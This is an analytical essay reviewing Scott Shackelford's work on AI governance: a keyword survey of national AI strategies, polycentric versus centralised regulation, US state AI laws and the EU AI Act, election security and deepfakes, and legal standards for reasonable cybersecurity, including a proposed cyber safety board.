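The authors wrote that countries probably differed most in practice on privacy, even though they used its keywords at broadly similar rates. They also reported that no country had a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI at the time. They returned to self-driving cars to illustrate the problem of accountability, since it may be unclear after a crash whether to blame the owner, the software developer or the manufacturer.

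The paper only partly answers the question about human rights in its title. Austria and Italy discussed fundamental rights directly, but the review found no mention of them in the US defence documents it covered. Countries that wrote about human-centred design tended to cover the same topics, "though not generally on human rights".

### What the word counts measure

Shackelford and colleagues acknowledge several flaws. They say that "ethical" inflated the fairness count because governments often used it as a catch-all, and that discussion of fairness itself was shallow. The phrase "human resources" accounted for most of Japan's high score on human-centred design. They tried to remove phrases such as "social security" and "job security" from the security count, but "private" mostly referred to companies and "public" often to government.

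The article is inconsistent about which keyword was most common. It describes "human" as by far the most used across all themes, with more than 500 uses, but elsewhere it calls both "public" and "security" the most frequent keyword in the documents. The authors may have meant that "public" and "security" led only within their own themes, but they don't say so.

The ranking of themes has a deeper problem, because it depends on the search terms chosen for each theme. Accountability had more than thirty terms, including "law", "model", "framework" and "organization", while human-centred design had seven, including "HCI" (human-computer interaction). In a document about AI, "model" will often mean a piece of software. The public benefit list included "economy", "education" and "services", which would be common in almost any government plan. "Safety" was on the lists for both security and public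 benefit. Different but equally reasonable lists might have produced another order.

Combining the documents also gave the longest ones the most influence. Suppose keywords make up 5 percent of both the shortest and the longest document. If every keyword in the short one concerns privacy and none in the long one does, privacy's share of the keywords averages 50 percent across the two countries but is less than 5 percent in the combined text. The article's appendix avoids this problem by giving separate results for each country, but the overall ranking uses the combined totals.

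The choice of documents affected the results too. The authors made one exception to their rule against specialised texts, for a Canadian consultation on AI and privacy, and then found that Canada discussed consumer privacy more than any other country. Some of their evidence came from outside the governments concerned. For New Zealand they relied on a report by the AI Forum, a non-governmental association, and for Mexico they cited a white paper from the British Embassy there. They also attributed three proposed rules for AI to "New Zealand's Allen Institute", but the rules came from Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

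In a preliminary draft, Shackelford and colleagues tried to confirm the convergence with standard deviations, which measure how far countries differ from the average. Public benefit varied most, but its standard deviation stayed below ten percent of the overall word count. This is weak support for convergence, because a theme that averages 5 percent of the keywords can have a small deviation in absolute terms and still vary greatly from country to country. The draft also attributed the agreement on public benefit and human-centred design partly to "how ambiguous these terms may be". The published article omits both the check and this explanation, though the explanation seems right.

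### From shared wording to customary law

International lawyers accept official statements as one form of the state practice behind customary law, so the strategies are relevant evidence. But the sense of legal obligation is mostly missing, because most of the strategies set out what a government hopes to do. Norway's promise to set transparency requirements for new public systems is fairly specific, but it doesn't suggest that Norway thought it owed this to other countries.

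Keyword counts can't show whether two governments support the same rule. A plan to expand surveillance and a warning against it may both score highly on security. For a better test, researchers could choose a precise rule, such as a duty to tell people when an algorithm has decided their case, and check how many governments had adopted it, whether they followed it, and whether they described it as a legal obligation. The 2022 survey is useful for choosing rules to test, and its authors call their findings a starting point.

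They give other reasons for caution. Broad principles can become meaningless, and somebody has to decide what "fair" means. Finland's strategy acknowledged that nobody had yet specified what transparency and trustworthiness required in practice. They also question whether AI should have a separate strategy at all, since other technologies raise the same data and security problems. They add that the impact of national cybersecurity strategies, which governments have been writing since the early 2000s, remains unclear.

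They write that polycentric arrangements are not necessarily "more robust or successful than other governance models". Having many authorities can be a strength, "but only if such efforts are coordinated". Otherwise they expect gridlock and a chaotic fracturing of governance. These concessions are important because the case for polycentric governance then depends on showing that the authorities coordinate, which a survey of separately written strategies can't do.

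### One authority or many

Cihon and colleagues, then at Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, asked whether a single international institution would coordinate AI policy better, a question the survey leaves open. They looked at how centralised and fragmented regimes had performed in trade, the environment and other fields.

They argue first that a centralised body would have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose common rules are the basis of international trade, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental governance has no comparable central body. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. They also argue that a single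 body would save money. When many forums discuss AI at once, poorer countries and civil society groups can't afford to attend them all, and each forum has to hire its own experts, who are scarce.

One argument against a central body to govern AI is that negotiations could take too long. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. AI could change several times during a negotiation that long. A central body may also be easier for companies to capture, and if it fails, it may block better proposals. It would probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because the countries that lead in AI have the least reason to accept limits.

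Elinor Ostrom argued that many centres can experiment and learn from one another. Cihon and colleagues reply that this relies on something like an invisible hand among institutions. Strong states can take an issue to whichever forum suits them, as developed countries did when they moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO. A few states and companies also control most of the computing power and expertise that AI needs. This concentration lets them block a central regime, but it would also make one easier to enforce, since inspectors would have fewer data centres and chipmakers to watch.

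They argue that a well-designed central authority for AI could help if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They don't conclude that AI needs such an authority now. In the meantime, they would monitor whether existing institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions take steps to work together, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps. They suggest using expert surveys, maps of the links between institutions, and software that checks texts for contradictions. Such monitoring would test Shackelford's theory much better than counting how often governments use the same words.

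More recent work still favours distributed governance, at least for shared AI resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "polycentric and nested" system in which individuals contribute to a project, a foundation or cooperative holds the rights and makes collective decisions, and standards and public infrastructure surround them all. Each layer supplies what the one inside it lacks. The paper suggests requiring publicly funded computing centres to account for their environmental impact, which is practical because the state already provides the resource and can set conditions on its use. The model is harder to apply to a company that owns its computers and doesn't want to join, or to rival governments with no outer layer around them.

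People disagree partly because they have different problems in mind. Local regulators may know best how a hospital should use a diagnostic tool, and a mistake in one region need not harm another. But if a dangerous system can do damage worldwide, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful country. The Ostroms' theory allows a polycentric system to include a strong central body for such problems. Shackelford and Dockery's call for nesting suggests a similar arrangement, but the hard part is deciding which powers to give the centre.

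### The test of US state laws

American states offer a current test of whether many regulators amount to a coordinated system. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and that almost 150 became law. The laws cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and AI that escapes human control. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media obscure the policy issues by calling all of this "AI legislation".

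The three questions from Cihon and colleagues help to assess these state laws. States do well at filling gaps, as they did with self-driving vehicles. The number of laws is a poor measure of conflict, because a deepfake law in one state and a hiring law in another can coexist. Conflict arises when two states impose incompatible requirements on the same company for the same product.

Coordination is the weakest part of the case. Legislators take some account of other states when they borrow from their bills, but they can copy a bad definition as easily as a good one. The evidence would be stronger if states shared definitions, accepted one another's audits or revised their laws after seeing results elsewhere. Agreements between every pair of the 50 states would take 1,225 negotiations, whereas adopting a common standard would take 50 decisions. Even a system with no central regulator may therefore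 need somebody to write the standard.

Congress could instead override the states, as the SELF DRIVE Act would do for vehicle design. That would remove conflicts between state rules, but it would also end some of the state experiments that make polycentric governance valuable. If Congress overrides state safety rules before NHTSA has binding standards of its own, the companies will be left to govern themselves.

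## His positions on AI law, elections and company security

In his articles on AI, Shackelford says more about how regulators should work together than about which rules they should write. He is more specific about elections and company security, and his work on security standards is the best guide to how he might divide AI regulation between governments and industry.

### AI law

Shackelford and his co-authors reported in the 2022 survey of national strategies that no country had a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI. That changed when the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call it the world's first omnibus AI regulation and trace its structure to European product safety law. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes systems for purposes such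 as hiring or lending as "high-risk", and their makers must assess and document them before sale, much as they would a medical device.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The EU has the comprehensive statute that Shackelford and his co-authors found missing, but its most demanding part won't bind companies for at least another year.

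One reason for the delay, and one relevant to his approach, was that technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies fill in the technical detail. If a company follows their standards, the law presumes that it complies. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the requirements before the standards were ready.

American states have used a similar method for cybersecurity. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) describe in *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* how states acted when Congress gave companies little guidance. Some required "reasonable" security, as California did for connected devices. Ohio instead offered a safe harbour, which gives companies that follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's, a defence in data breach lawsuits.

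The same division of labour could work for AI, with states requiring reasonable care and giving a defence to companies that follow a recognised standard. This is an inference from Shackelford's work on cybersecurity, but Texas's 2025 AI law includes such a defence, based on NIST's framework for managing AI risk. If many states used the same framework, companies would face fewer conflicts between state laws.

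Critics of state regulation doubt that this would be enough. *The Federalist's Dilemma* accepts that state experiments are usually valuable but argues that a patchwork of laws is "far from ideal" for AI, which is an interstate and global business. It calls for a national moratorium on state AI laws. Bowen and Lölfing (2026), in *Patchwork vs Framework*, add that companies operating in both the United States and the EU face growing compliance problems because the two systems differ so much.

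In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the original provision would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. It concluded that overriding all state laws was probably unnecessary for now and that Congress could begin with national security risks. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argued that Republicans and Democrats both had good reasons to support state laws.

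The Carnegie position fits the Ostroms' theory better than a moratorium does. A state can judge whether an employer's hiring software treats applicants fairly, but it is poorly placed to find out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Under the theory, a national body would assess the weapons risk, and nothing in the theory justifies suspending state oversight of hiring software while Congress decides what to do.

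### Elections

Shackelford's work on elections began with *Making Democracy Harder to Hack* (Shackelford, Schneier and colleagues, 2017), written after Russian government hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's email servers. He and his coauthors examined whether the United States should classify voting machines as critical infrastructure, a status that gives a sector priority for federal security help. Many officials feared a federal takeover of elections, which states and counties run, but the Department of Homeland Security made the designation in January 2017.

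By 2020, Shackelford was as concerned about disinformation as about how votes were counted. In *The battle against disinformation is global*, an op-ed for The Conversation, Shackelford (2020) wrote that Russian interference in 2016 had reached more than 126 million Americans on Facebook alone. He also noted that the United States was behind 80 of 116 documented attempts to influence elections between 1945 and 2000. In *Defending Democracy*, Shackelford, Raymond and colleagues (2020) recommended paper ballots, risk-limiting audits and "deeper structural interventions" against misinformation and digital repression.

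In the post *Securing Democracies in an Age of Instability*, Douzet, Ankersen and Shackelford (2025) listed deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video of something that did not happen) among the new threats to democracy, alongside insecure voting machines and connected devices. The post introduced an edited volume, *Securing Democracies*, which covers both election infrastructure and disinformation.

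The case for paper ballots and audits is strong. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check randomly drawn paper ballots against the reported result until the evidence for it is strong enough, or they count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5 percent, a wrong result has at most a 5 percent chance of going uncorrected. If a candidate really won 55 percent of a two-way vote, one common method needs about 600 ballots on average. At 51 percent, it needs about 15,000. These numbers hardly depend on how many people voted, so an audit of a large state can require relatively few ballots unless the race is close. The audit works even if hackers control every machine, provided that officials have kept the paper ballots safe.

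People may distrust an election even when the count is accurate. In their introduction to the volume, Shackelford and colleagues note that federal officials called the 2020 election the "most secure in American history", yet distrust reached record levels and a mob attacked the Capitol. They therefore want platforms to limit disinformation and democracies to share intelligence about threats. They also praise Australia for reclassifying its political parties as critical infrastructure, which brings stricter cybersecurity rules, according to the 2025 post. It is unclear which rules these are, since political parties are not among the eleven sectors in Australia's main critical infrastructure statute. A European Parliament committee has adopted a draft report that calls for giving electoral infrastructure the same status, though Tech Policy Press' *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure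 Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* notes that the report would not bind governments.

In their account, foreign disinformation typically spreads in three steps. A state-sponsored outlet invents a story, less careful media repeat it, and "agents of influence", who may not know its origin, carry it further. In the 1980s, the KGB planted a claim in an Indian newspaper that the US government had created AIDS, and by 1987 Dan Rather had mentioned it on the CBS Evening News. Generative AI makes the first step almost effortless. It helps less with the other two steps, because somebody still has to get the story to people who will believe it.

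The 2024 elections fit that explanation. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen. Most of its argument rests on older research about persuasion. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on whether people thought the election legitimate. If campaigns that spend billions can barely influence voters, cheaper fakes probably won't influence them much.

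Shackelford's warnings may still be right. Safeguards may have helped in 2024, since PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that TikTok labelled some AI-generated content and OpenAI stopped people from generating images of real people. Even a very small effect can also decide a race as close as Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. But Shackelford's figure of 126 million Facebook users measures how many people the material reached, and he offers little evidence that it changed their votes. He and his co-editors concede that nobody can be certain of the long-term impact, and they cite one study that found no lasting effect from Russia's efforts in 2016. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could reduce trust in elections and distract from problems such as voter disenfranchisement.

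The remedies in *Securing Democracies* are less suited to domestic deepfakes. Shackelford and his co-editors acknowledge that domestic groups can use the same tools as foreign governments, but sharing intelligence among allies does nothing about an advertisement that an American campaign pays for openly. Most state laws on political deepfakes require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Stricter laws raise free speech problems. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one under the First Amendment and the other because Section 230 protects platforms. The editors also warn democracies against silencing legitimate dissent in the name of fighting disinformation. Requiring disclosure is safer, though a label may not undo the impression a convincing fake has made.

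Voters can also get bad information from AI without anyone trying to deceive them. Hendrix (2026) observes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now ask chatbots about elections. Election officials could reduce mistakes in the answers by giving AI companies accurate, current data. Polycentric governance is better suited to this kind of cooperation than to the fight against hostile states.

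### Company security

Shackelford mainly complains that the law on company security often requires "reasonable" protection without saying what that means. American courts can make the word more precise with a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, including losses to other people. By that test, a firm in the shared network that refused to spend 3 for a total benefit of 10 would be unreasonable, while the one with old equipment could reasonably refuse to spend 12. Liability can therefore account for differences between firms, which a uniform order can't. But victims have to sue, and they often can't prove whose insecure machine harmed them.

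Ohio's safe harbour gives companies more certainty, but a firm can follow a framework on paper and still be insecure, leaving its customers without compensation. Relying on current company practice is also risky. CFR's *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity*, a short piece that shares its title with the 2023 article, describes knowledge of that practice as essential to forming a legal standard. Such knowledge helps show what firms can afford, but if most firms underinvest, as Shackelford's own work suggests, a standard based on common practice would excuse them. Hand rejected that approach in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though few of their competitors had them.

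AI makes a fixed security standard go out of date faster. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research showing that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face. According to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026), the security company Check Point found that AI had begun to operate within live attacks as well as helping criminals prepare them. AI can also help defenders find flaws in their software, but security professionals in Campus Technology's *AI Shifts Cybersecurity Focus from Finding Flaws to Fixing Them* (2026) say that repairing those flaws in time is now the harder task.

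Suppose a company takes 20 days to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and attackers need 30 days to exploit it. The company is safe because it installs the fix first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the company is exposed for 15 days, even though it still follows the same framework. A useful definition of "reasonable" would have to include how quickly a company fixes flaws, and it would have to change as attacks change. That is a reason to leave the details to a standards body that can revise them faster than a legislature can.

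In 2018, Shackelford and Austin Brady, then a student at Indiana, examined the case for a National Cybersecurity Safety Board to learn from successful cyberattacks. It would be modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. Shackelford later promoted the idea with a former NTSB chairman, and Shackelford and Hart (2021) presented it to a Defense Department-sponsored information centre in *The Case for a National Cybersecurity Safety Board*. Slides for the proposal in Black Hat's *The Case For A National Cybersecurity Safety Board* (2021) include a survey in which about 88 percent of organisations outside critical infrastructure said they took steps to prevent incidents. An investigation after an attack can show whether such steps worked, which can't be determined from the survey answers.

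The NTSB looks for causes and makes recommendations, and leaves punishment to others. It can compel evidence, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes. A similar arrangement would answer some of the objections to a cyber board. In a 2021 interview for *Why We're Still Debating an NTSB for Cyberattacks*, published by the security software company Tanium, Shackelford said that industry, regulators and privacy advocates all had objections to the idea.

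President Biden created a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order in 2021. It did some useful work, and in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. But it had no power to compel evidence. Wheeler (2024) told a Senate committee that the board needed subpoena power, which it would rarely use, and technical staff who could work alongside the victims of an attack. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended that Congress establish the board in law to help it withstand political pressure. That concern proved justified in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

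AI gives an independent board more to investigate. Check Point also found, according to Campus Technology, that businesses take on new security risks when they deploy their own AI systems. If attackers hijacked such a system, other companies would need to know what it had permission to do, who approved those permissions and whether anyone noticed the warning signs. The attacked company would be best placed to answer, but would also have strong reasons to present the answers favourably. A board could check the company's account and publish the lessons without having to decide who should pay. It could not investigate every attack, so it would have to choose the few that other companies could learn the most from.

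An American board might also be unable to compel records that a multinational company keeps abroad. Aviation handles this through a treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under its rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where the plane was registered, designed and built may take part, as may the operator's home country. This is the kind of nested governance Shackelford recommends, but cyber investigators have no equivalent treaty. A national board would have to rely on voluntary cooperation until governments agreed on one.
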